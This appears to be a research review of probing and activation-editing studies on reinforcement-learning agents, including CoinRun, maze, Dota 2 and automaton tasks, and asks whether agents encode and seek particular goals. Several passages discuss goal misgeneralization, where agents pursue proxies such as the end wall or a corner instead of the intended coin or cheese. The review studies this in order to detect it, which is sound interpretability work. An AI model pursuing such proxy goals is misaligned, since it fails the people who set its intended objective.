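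Lambrechts and colleagues also added quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state came to hold more information about the relevant facts and less about the irrelevant quantities. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible policy. With four irrelevant quantities, the network still held more information about them than about the relevant facts, because the irrelevant quantities varied so much. Training on reward seems to remove irrelevant information slowly and incompletely.

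*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses linear probes to compare trained and untrained networks. The networks predict future reward but take no actions, so they correspond only to an agent's value estimate. The tasks come from experiments with mice, in which a reward follows an odor after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The reward always comes in one version of the task but fails to come 10% of the time in the other, which leaves the network unsure whether a reward will follow an odor. Linear probes for the belief had an $R^2$ of 0.61 and 0.67 in the two versions, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for untrained networks.

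Two further findings limit what these scores show. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, although the belief was much harder to decode from them. Accurate reward prediction therefore doesn't require a full belief state. Some untrained networks with suitably scaled random weights also supported good linear readouts of the belief, because a random recurrent network keeps a trace of recent inputs. The trained and untrained networks differed in how their activity changed over time. When no reward follows an odor in the second version, the correct belief returns to its resting state after about 15 time steps. The trained networks mostly did the same, while the best untrained ones took about 200.

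A probe can also succeed on a network that has not condensed its history into a belief. If an agent stored every sound in Tiger separately, a capable probe could still compute the belief from them. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits mappings in both directions, from the agent's states to the correct beliefs and back. An agent that stored every sound would fail the reverse test, because each belief would correspond to many of its states. The paper also checks that actions chosen from the mapped states earn as much reward.

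Agents trained only on reward matched the correct beliefs less closely on this stricter test than agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward, even when both acted optimally. The gap mattered most in tasks where the agent had to seek out information. In one such task, one of ten levers gives five times as much reward as the others. An eleventh lever gives little reward, but the amount reveals which of the ten is best. Only the agents with the extra prediction task learned the optimal policy in such tasks. An agent that never pulls the eleventh lever can't encode what it would have revealed, so a failed probe may reflect poor exploration rather than poor memory.

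### Capture the flag and Dota 2

In large games, researchers can't calculate the correct belief, so they probe for facts that the game engine records. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained at DeepMind to play capture the flag in the game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and each agent sees only its own first-person view.

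The study used 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. Each question covered five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, giving 200 facts in total. Linear probes predicted the answers from the agent's recurrent state, using 4.5 million game situations split by episode. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing gives 50%.

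The average decoding score rose over 450,000 training games. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging opponents and about the teammate. The score for decoding whether both flags lay dropped away from their bases was 91% for the final agent, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit that was active only when the teammate held the flag was enough to decode it.

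Comparison with an untrained network shows that training made many game facts easier to decode, but the results are less convincing as evidence of memory. The screen displays the status of the flags, so a probe for "both flags dropped" may be decoding a copy of the display. One unit that encoded whether an opponent held the flag responded to the opponent carrying it, and then to the on-screen display once the flag was back. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report probes on the image alone. Questions about whether the agent had recently seen its teammate are better tests of memory, although 20 frames is little more than a second at the agents' 15 observations per second. The agents were also trained on extra tasks, including predicting reward from images, which may have led them to retain more than they would have from the game's rewards alone.

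Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, studied predictions much further into the future. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in the game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. The researchers trained multilayer probes on its recurrent state to predict which enemy buildings a character would destroy, which buildings its team would lose, where it would go, and whether it would soon kill or die. They also predicted the character's future gold and how its wealth would rank within the team.

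For an event such as the fall of a tower, the training label was

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\,x_t),\qquad \gamma=1-\tfrac{1}{900}$$

where $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. An event $T$ steps away therefore has the label $\gamma^T$. At about 7.5 steps per second, this is 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so for anything later, the probe's own prediction at the end of the slice supplied the label.

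Raiman and colleagues report evidence that the agents plan 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In another, the probes stopped predicting an attack when an enemy came to defend the tower. On 1,000 games of self-play, predictions of the team's own successes stopped improving about 10,000 versions into training, while predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving until training ended at version 56,000.

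The enemy predictions show why the word "planning" goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI Five doesn't decide which towers the enemy attacks, so a probe that predicts those attacks must be forecasting from the state of the game. It could forecast the team's own attacks in the same way, for example from where the characters are standing and which towers are already damaged. Raiman and colleagues did not report a baseline that used only the raw observations, and they did not edit the recurrent state to test whether a decoded target affects where the team goes. Researchers later did this kind of editing with Sokoban agents.

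### A partner's abilities and intentions

Another agent's speed or goal is hidden even when that agent is in full view. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. The trained agent worked with partners who differed in how fast they could do each job, and it could tell its partner which job to do.

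At the start of an episode, linear probes on the agent's recurrent state predicted the partner's speeds no better than a baseline trained on random data. Accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work. The probes were much less accurate on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs. They did worse on those agents than even on agents that had trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can use the information.

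The loophole described earlier could explain part of this difference. An agent that can assign jobs tends to give its partner the job the partner does faster, so a probe could learn which job that is from the agent's own recent commands. An agent that can't assign jobs gives no such commands. A probe trained only on the commands would show how much they reveal. In addition, the probe was trained and tested on the same partners, so the test doesn't show that it would work for a new one.

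A smaller test from 2026, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, builds on the Sokoban probes of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents in a 9-by-7 grid each receive a private goal at the end of one of three corridors, and they lose reward if they collide. The author trained a modified version of the Sokoban network and probed one agent's recurrent state for the corridor its partner would choose. The probe's macro F1 rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by step 5.

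But the agent can see its partner move, and after five steps the partner may already be at the entrance to its corridor. A probe on the partner's current position would show whether the agent's memory adds anything. The author also warns that the decoded intent may be an artifact of the two agents sharing one set of weights. Adding the probe's directions to the recurrent state did not change the agent's route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor shifted the next action more than a random direction did. The author thinks the policy reads this information along other directions, but the agent may not use it at all.

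The method did not work in Overcooked. The author used existing agents whose networks compress the board into 64 numbers before the recurrent layer, so their memory had no positions to match with squares in the kitchen. Adding a direction for the concept "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell whether this had changed where the agent placed the dish or which player it treated as holding the dish. Mon-Williams and colleagues decoded partners' speeds from Overcooked agents with a similar type of recurrent layer, so a memory without a spatial layout can still encode facts about a partner.

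## Can an agent earn reward without encoding the state of its task?

An agent can earn full reward without encoding the state of its task if the same actions work in all the states it fails to tell apart. How often this happens depends on the task. In a 2026 study of 153 small random tasks, agents that did not encode the hidden state usually earned little reward.

### What an optimal policy has to distinguish

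The theory of state abstraction describes which differences between states an agent can ignore. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that sorts states into groups. If $\phi(s)=\phi(s')$, an agent that receives only the group can't tell $s$ from $s'$. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network's internal features can count as a state abstraction, so the theory applies to activations too.

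Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged these abstractions in a hierarchy. The finest groups two states together only if every action has the same consequences in both, while the coarsest does so if they have the same optimal action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits them with showing that grouping by optimal action is the coarsest abstraction that preserves the optimal policy.

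If an agent is in a corridor of ten squares and the coin is always at the right end, the optimal action is always to go right. The agent could have identical activations on every square, encoding neither its own position nor the coin's, and still play perfectly. If the coin can be on any square, there are 90 ways to place the agent and coin on different squares, but the optimal action depends only on whether the coin is to the agent's left or right. The agent must then encode which side the coin is on, but not how far away it is.

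Training an agent to estimate value encourages it to encode more, because discounted future reward depends on the distance to the coin. But when the coin is always at the right end, the distance to the end wall predicts that reward equally well, so training doesn't favor encoding the coin over encoding the wall.

The theory describes which information a trained agent can do without, but an agent may need some of that information while learning. According to *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024), planning with states grouped by optimal action may not recover the optimal policy, because the groups preserve which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Training also does not discard everything an agent could do without, since Lambrechts and colleagues found irrelevant quantities in their recurrent networks.

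### Agents with many goals

The corridor agent has only one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as an input and acts deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach A, then B", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the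 probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose a jump succeeds with probability 0.35. For each $k$, the agent must either press a red button and then succeed in at most $k$ of its next 20 jumps, or press a blue button and then succeed in more than $k$. The chance of at most 6 successes is 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is 60%, so an optimal agent presses blue for every $k$ up to 6 and red from 7 onward. From this switch, an observer can infer that the jump succeeds about a third of the time, without looking inside the agent.

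Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states, the average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences.

This is consistent with the corridor example because the theorem doesn't cover agents with a single goal. A second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state without having learned the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also criticize the good regulator theorem, an older result often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state, such as "go right".

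Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's policy, so their result shows little about its activations. The network must contain the information in some form, but the theorem doesn't establish where, or whether a probe could read it. The model also consists of general facts, such as how often a jump succeeds, which a network can store in its weights. Researchers use probes to decode facts about the current situation, such as where the coin is in this level.

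*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the full state. For the goals used in the proof, an agent can be optimal by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random. It has to know how likely the transition in question is, which is a general fact about the environment, but it never has to know its current state. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to true states. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

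### Hidden automata

Allchin tested directly whether training on reward leads an agent to encode a hidden state. Each task is a finite automaton, with a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. At each step of an episode, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability $c$, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, the time remaining and whether it controls the current step, but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state, which requires an even number of 1s in the parity task and symbols that form a binary number divisible by 3 in the mod-3 task.

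Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate. With $r$ steps left in state $q$, it is

$$V(q,r)=c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)+(1-c)\,\mathbb E_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others. In the parity task, an ideal agent always succeeds if it controls the last step, and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so the best rate is 0.75. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this number. Random play succeeds half the time, for a normalized reward of 0.67. To do much better, an agent must know at the last step whether the count is odd or even.

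Allchin also trained a linear probe for the true state and used supervised training to test what the network could encode. Considering these results alongside the reward distinguishes a perception gap, where only the supervised network encodes the state, from a planning gap, where the agent encodes the state but earns little reward.

The recurrent network passed the supervised test on both parity and mod-3, so the failures below are failures of learning. Allchin compared PPO with A2C, a simpler training method. Allchin also compared giving every action full credit for the final reward with giving earlier actions less credit. "Probe gain" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

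| Training | Parity reward | Parity probe gain | Mod-3 reward | Mod-3 probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

A skilled agent keeps the automaton in a few favorable states, so guessing the most common state is right more often and a decoder has less room to improve on that guess. Even agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the true state gained only 0.36 on mod-3 and 0.28 on parity. The best mod-3 agents gained 0.34 without that loss, so they encoded almost as much of the state as agents trained to do so.

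Five times as much training raised the mod-3 reward of A2C with full credit to 0.95 and its probe gain to 0.34. On parity, the reward stayed at the level of random play and the gain at 0.02. A probe may therefore fail on one task because the agent had too little training, and on another because of a problem that more training doesn't easily fix.

### Why some states are hard to learn

Allchin found a property of the automaton that helps to predict these failures before any training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state. Two tasks with two states each show the difference:

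| Task | Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an even number of 1s | even | even | odd |
| | odd | odd | even |
| End with a 0 | last symbol was 0 | last symbol was 0 | last symbol was 1 |
| | last symbol was 1 | last symbol was 0 | last symbol was 1 |

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that any given symbol takes the even and odd states to different states. The agent therefore has to account for every symbol since the start. In the other task, the latest symbol alone determines the state, so the agent only has to remember that symbol.

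Allchin then generated 153 new automata with 3 to 7 states and trained five PPO agents on each. The probe's recovery is its improvement over always giving the most common answer, as a share of the largest possible improvement. An automaton counted as a perception gap if average recovery was below 0.5, and as a planning gap if recovery was higher but normalized reward was below 0.85.

| Automata | Perception gap | Planning gap | State recovered and reward high |
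|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The property is a useful warning sign, but it has exceptions. Mod-3 is a permutation automaton that PPO learned well, and 20 of the 50 other automata also had perception gaps. The totals can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are in general, because Allchin deliberately included many automata that are rare among random ones.

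This is probably because reward carries little information about early actions. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An early action then affects the final reward only if the agent controls every remaining step, which has a probability of about 0.1% with ten steps left. Allchin proves a bound of this kind for agents whose later actions don't respond to earlier symbols, but doesn't claim that it explains how real agents learn.

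Changing the task increased both reward and probe gain. On a mod-5 task, agents had an average reward of 0.50 and a probe gain of 0.17. An extra observation that revealed the state 10% of the time raised these to 0.90 and 0.38, and adding a loss for predicting that observation raised them further, to 0.93 and 0.47. In the original task, adding a symbol that leaves the state unchanged raised reward to 0.89 but probe gain only to 0.27. An agent with such a symbol can stay in the accepting state once it gets there, which may make it less important to distinguish the other states.

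### High reward without the state

Only 2 of the 106 automata with perception gaps had a normalized reward of at least 0.85, and their median normalized reward was 0.48. In these tasks, agents that did not encode the state rarely did well.

One objection to this result, based on state abstraction, is that the probe may have tested for distinctions that an optimal agent doesn't need. Allchin checked this by merging states that had the same best achievable reward and the same optimal actions at every number of remaining steps. This simplified 28 of the automata but didn't change how any of them was classified. The merging may still have kept some unnecessary distinctions, because an agent needs only the best action for the current step. A multilayer probe also confirmed 103 of the 106 gaps.

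The way Allchin chose the tasks may partly explain why agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the state. Allchin excluded automata on which random play did nearly as well as optimal play, and a random automaton is unlikely to contain a simple cue that always coincides with the accepting state. CoinRun has such a cue, the end wall beside the coin, so we can't infer from these automata that a successful CoinRun agent probably encodes the coin.

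Low reward alone doesn't show whether an agent has a perception gap or a planning gap. On a task where the string must end in 1000, the probe gain was 0.62 but the reward was only 0.41, which is a planning gap. On a task based on the check digit of product barcodes, the agents also earned little reward, but the probe gain was only 0.03, which is a perception gap. Confirming the perception gap required a careful supervised test of whether the network could represent the barcode state. The supervised network failed to learn the state from 10,000 training samples, which would have suggested that it couldn't represent it, but learned it perfectly from 104,000.

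Allchin also ran a preliminary version with the language model Qwen2.5-3B. In some runs, reward rose close to the maximum and then collapsed below the level of random play, while a linear probe could still decode the state with a balanced accuracy of about 0.8, compared with at most 0.2 by chance. The probe could decode the state in every run with high reward. However, the state was already partly decodable before training, so high reward without a decodable state was less likely than in a network that starts from random weights.

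The study has other limits. Most of the automata are very small, the reward comes only at the end, and the agent must compute the state from a long history. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin is visible in a single image, so if an agent fails to encode it, the difficulty of assigning credit to early actions probably has little to do with the failure.

### Do better agents encode more?

In some settings, agents with more decodable states do learn faster. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, agents rearrange the tiles of a picture on a 3-by-3 grid, and probes predict the arrangement. Agents with higher probe accuracy tended to need fewer training steps (correlation $r=-0.81$). The table gives examples for agents trained with SAC.

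| Variant of SAC | Pictures in training | Probe accuracy | Million steps to 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With data augmentation | 5 | 98.66% | 0.42 |
| Standard | 5 | 97.63% | 0.91 |
| With self-prediction | 5 | 94.31% | 3.68 |
| With a variational autoencoder | 5 | 78.21% | 5.30 |
| With self-prediction | 10 | 75.48% | not reached in 10 |

Part of the correlation arose because adding more pictures both lowered probe accuracy and slowed learning. Each agent also trained its encoder and policy together, so the study can't show whether encoding the tiles better led to faster learning or the reverse. Agents that had mastered their training pictures solved almost no puzzles made from new ones, so the relationship may not hold out of distribution.

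The 2022 Atari study by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence that decodable information helps learning, because the encoders were trained before the agents. The researchers trained encoders on recorded play without showing them any rewards, froze them, and then trained agents on top of them in nine games. The agents' game scores correlated significantly with the encoders' scores on the reward probe. The correlation was weaker for a probe that predicted an expert's action, at 0.57 or 0.39 depending on how the researchers averaged the game scores. These probes did not test for object positions, so the study doesn't show that good agents encode them.

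Allchin found almost no relationship across tasks between the probe gain and the shortfall in reward (correlation −0.29). Among nine tasks on which agents clearly underperformed, the probe gain ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

Even when the correlation across agents is strong, individual agents can be large exceptions. A correlation of −0.81 accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in learning speed. In the Atari study, two encoders scored nearly the same on the reward probe (67.4 and 67.7), but their agents' average game scores were 0.50 and 0.83, where 1 is human level. A different average gave 0.45 and 0.38, which reversed their order. The Pong agent described earlier is a more extreme exception. It won every point even though linear probes could barely decode the ball's exact position.

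A correlation is also most informative when an agent's task requires the decoded fact. In a sliding puzzle, the arrangement of the tiles determines the best move, so an agent that solves the puzzle reliably must encode much of that arrangement. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent can do as well by heading for the end wall as by heading for the coin, so its skill in those levels is almost no evidence about whether it encodes the coin.

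## What can decoding establish about an agent's beliefs and goals?

Decoding can show that an agent detected a coin it passed, or that it probably didn't, but not what the agent was seeking. To find that out, a researcher also has to edit the decoded fact in the agent's activations, watch what the agent does, and check that it could have reached the coin.

### A test for each explanation

If the agent missed the coin because it did not detect it, probes for the coin's position should fail on those episodes. The activations should come from moments when the coin is on screen and the agent can still turn toward it, and the probe's training levels should include many in which the agent misses the coin. These episodes are also a stricter test, because the probe can't predict the coin's position from the agent's next moves.

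If the agent detected the coin but the information did not reach the action, the probe should succeed in some layers, then either fail in later ones or decode something that has no effect. The maze agent comes closest to a real example. Channels halfway through its network mark the cheese, but *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that channels in the last convolutional layer often point to the corner. The author hypothesizes that many components each push for an action, and that the mouse goes to the cheese if the total push toward it is stronger than the total push toward the corner. If so, it may be partly true that the information did not reach the action and partly true that the agent was heading for something else.

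To find out whether the agent is seeking the coin, a researcher can edit the activations so that the coin's decoded position changes. An agent that seeks coins should head for the new position. If the agent's actions change in some other way, it probably uses the position for another purpose, such as jumping over the coin.

Finally, the agent may have sought the coin but lacked the skill to reach it. General competence doesn't rule this out. Langosco and colleagues describe gridworld policies that reliably navigate to the goal's former position, but this shows only that the policies can reach that position. A better check is to briefly retrain a copy of the agent with coins in the places where the agent missed them. If the copy soon collects nearly all of them, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. This check should come after the probe, because the retraining might teach the copy to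 detect coins rather than to reach them.

The table shows what each combination of results would suggest.

| Probe on missed coins | Effect of moving the decoded position | Can the agent reach the coin? | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in every layer, but works for a comparable object | Writing in a position draws the agent there | Yes | It did not detect the coin, and would have sought it |
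| Fails in every layer, but works for a comparable object | Writing in a position has no effect | Either | It did not detect the coin; whether it would have sought it is unknown |
| Succeeds early, fails in late layers | Editing the early layers has no effect | Either | The network lost the information before it affected the action |
| Succeeds up to the last layers | None | Either | It detected the coin but did not use the decoded information |
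| Succeeds | Changes actions, but does not draw the agent | Yes | It detected the coin and was not seeking it |
| Succeeds | Draws the agent | No | It sought the coin and could not reach it |
| Succeeds | Draws the agent in some places only | Yes | It seeks coins, but another tendency sometimes wins |

The last row fits the maze agent best. All these conclusions depend on the controls for probes and edits described earlier.

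### Two networks that behave alike

In a hypothetical example, two CoinRun networks, A and B, play the same 1,000 levels with moved coins. Both collect the coin in the same 600 levels and skip it in the other 400.

The researcher divides the screen into eight regions and trains a linear probe, on separate levels, to predict which region contains the coin. Always guessing the most common region would be right 20% of the time. On the 400 skipped levels, the researcher then edits a late convolutional layer to indicate a coin in an easy-to-reach region that has none. A random edit of the same size serves as the control.

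| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on the 600 collected levels | 86% | 87% |
| Probe accuracy on the 400 skipped levels | 22% | 84% |
| Same probe on raw pixels, both groups of levels | 41% | 41% |
| Skipped levels where the edit changes the next action | 300 | 124 |
| Skipped levels where a random edit does so | 16 | 16 |
| Skipped levels where the agent goes to the false coin | 280 | 18 |
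| Skipped levels where it goes there after a random edit | 14 | 14 |

Network A did not detect the coins it skipped. The probe's 22% accuracy is no better than guessing, since the standard error with 400 levels is about 2 percentage points. The images did contain the information, because the same kind of probe scored 41% on the pixels. Suppose the researcher also tries multilayer probes on every layer after the first, and these do no better. When the edit supplies the missing signal, A goes to the false coin in 280 of 400 levels, so it seeks coins that it detects.

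Network B detected the coins but did not seek them. The probe works almost as well on levels where B skipped the coin as on levels where B collected it. The false coin changes B's next action in 124 levels, compared with 16 for random edits, so the coin information affects what B does. But B hardly ever goes to the false coin. It presumably collected its 600 coins because they lay on its way to the end of the level. If a briefly retrained copy of B collects 385 of the 400 skipped coins, B could have reached them.

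If the edit had changed B's next action in only 16 levels, the conclusion would have been that B detected the coin but did not use the decoded information.

Averaging over all 1,000 levels would have hidden the difference between the groups. The probe's overall accuracy on A is 60%, well above the 41% for raw pixels, so a researcher who reported only the average would say A encodes the coin. Real results will often be less clear. A score of 50% on skipped levels, for example, could mean the network detects every coin weakly or half of them well.

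### When the agent's map is wrong

An agent might also encode the coin in the wrong place and head there. Researchers can look for this by judging its actions against the decoded state as well as the true one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 82.5% of a language model's moves in a gridworld were optimal on the map decoded from its activations, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid. This suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal, although some wrong moves would be optimal on such a map by chance. Replacing activations in single layers did not change the model's behavior, so the study doesn't establish that the model acts on the decoded map.

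### Is channel 55 a belief or a motive?

Even a representation that passes these tests can be described in more than one way. Channel 55 of the maze agent is active at the cheese's location, and manually setting one of its activations often sends the mouse to the corresponding place. Mini and colleagues describe the channel as part of the network's "goal-motivation circuits" and call the channels they edited a "motivational API".

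When the researchers first posted these results in 2023, a reader asked why they considered channel 55 part of a motivation to seek cheese and not the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves. An agent's belief about the cheese's location should also change then, but its desire for cheese need not.

One of the researchers replied that the cheese channels seem to start separate computations that each make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55. Another said that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for any part of the network that attracts the mouse to a location that moves with the cheese. On this definition, channel 55 is part of the motivation even if it only records a position, because a motivation must ultimately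 consist of parts that are not themselves motivations.

The reader agreed with that last point but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, because changing a belief might alter that agent's complicated plans in many ways. The researcher agreed, so they disagreed mainly about what to call the channel.

What the channel does is still a factual question. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains the relevant distinction with a grocery list. A shopping list specifies what should go in the bag, whereas an inventory should match what is already there, and any mismatch is an error in the inventory. Beliefs are like the inventory. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that a network can have representations that are not beliefs, because the standard of correctness for a belief is truth.

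*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for belief representations in language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. It argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Applied to channel 55, accuracy would mean that the channel marks the cheese correctly, including in mazes where the mouse goes elsewhere. Coherence would mean that the other cheese channels mark the same square, and uniformity would mean that channel 55 is equally accurate throughout the maze. The edits already give good evidence of use. But a motive to go to the cheese could also meet all four criteria, as long as it always pointed to the right square.

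### An experiment that could separate them

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the classic 1981 experiment. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and measures whether the rat still presses the lever when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get food, but continue if pressing has become a habit.

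*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines a version of the outcome devaluation test for AI agents, in which the experimenter sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The paper warns that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so the agent's behavior reveals little unless the experimenter also intervenes on its internals.

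The same approach could separate the two readings of channel 55. A researcher would train a new maze agent with a marker in the image that shows whether cheese is worth +10 or −10 points in this episode. The maze would also contain a gem that is always worth a little. Once the agent had learned to seek or avoid cheese as the marker indicated, the researcher would look for channels that track the cheese and run two tests:

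- **Compare the same maze with each marker.** A channel that works like a belief should mark the cheese equally strongly in both cases. A channel that works like a motive to approach should mark it only when the cheese is worth having.
- **Add false cheese to the channel when cheese costs points.** If the channel works like a belief, the mouse should avoid the false cheese. If it works like an instruction to go there, the mouse should approach.

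The second test is more informative because it shows whether the same information can serve opposite purposes. It would be hard to run on the original agent, which has no memory and no such marker. The researcher could make cheese undesirable only by retraining the network, which might also change channel 55.

The original agent may have no distinction between belief and motive. Cheese was always worth reaching during its training, so a code for "cheese is here" and a code for "go here" would have been equally useful, and the reward did not favor developing both. Millikan argues that some representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, describe the world and direct action at the same time. The Heist channels that seem to mark where items remain to be collected might be another example. Training with the marker would favor separate codes, because the same cheese would require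 opposite actions depending on the marker. Whether a code is a belief or a motive may therefore be a question with a clear answer only for the agent trained this way.

### What an agent's choices show about perception

If two objects' positions vary at random, an agent that reliably chooses one over the other must distinguish them. A probe that can't distinguish them from that agent's activations has missed information the agent uses. Researchers can therefore use behavior to check a probe without knowing how the network encodes the objects.

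Reaching an object is weaker evidence. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), some agents reached an object in an average of 38 steps when both objects in the maze were invisible, compared with 96 steps for random movement. The researchers do not know how, but the agents may have learned an efficient way to search.

An agent's ranking of several objects can help show that it detects an object it doesn't choose, which a single preference doesn't show. Suppose an agent prefers crosses to plus signs and plus signs to rings. If it goes straight to the plus sign when the alternative is a ring, it must detect plus signs. When it later passes a plus sign on its way to a cross, it probably detects that plus sign too.

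This argument requires consistent preferences. Brown and Young found them in their maze agents across 24 objects, including some with a color or shape that had never appeared in training. They fitted a score for each object and another for reaching neither object, and the objects' average score was lower than the score for reaching neither. A probe would add the most evidence about objects that an agent rarely pursues.

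The agents' preferences extended to new objects that shared a color or shape with the training goal. Shape usually mattered more than color, but this depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Brown and Young fitted a simple model of this. Let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for the rest, and let $M$ be a table of how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. If all values start at zero, training on goal $g$ gives another object $o$ the relative value

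$$\frac{v_o}{v_g}=\frac{\phi_o^\top M\phi_g}{\phi_g^\top M\phi_g}$$

According to the fitted table, for an agent trained on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the goal's value and a red ring has 25%. For an agent trained on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42% and a red ring has 47%. The results differ mainly because the entry for cross (8.9) is much larger than those for red (4.5) and diamond (3.5).

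Earlier training also affected what the agents pursued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, so an agent that moves past its current goal may be seeking an older one. When both goals were red, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the second goal's shape. If such an agent ignores a blue cross, it may never have learned to detect the shape, or it may detect the shape but not value it. Both cases would produce the same choices, but a probe for shape could distinguish them.

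### Whether the labels fit the network

All these tests use facts that a researcher chose to label, and the network's own categories may be different. For example, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears only in the image's red channel, where a yellow line looks much the same, so the researchers expected the agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem. But about half the agents went for each object. The researchers could not explain this, and neither "line" nor "red" describes what all of these agents learned to seek.

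Brown and Young's fitted table raises a similar doubt about shapes, because training on a diamond raised the value of a circle but lowered that of a ring. At a resolution of 16 by 16 pixels, the network may not group shapes the way people do.

The same problem could affect the CoinRun agent. Suppose its network has learned to respond to a coin beside a wall, but not to either one alone. A probe for coins in the open would fail. It would be correct to conclude that the agent did not detect the coin, but incomplete, because the network does respond to coins in the only setting where they appeared in training. Nothing in that training separated the coin from its surroundings, so the question of whether the agent "sought the coin" in ordinary levels has no clear answer.

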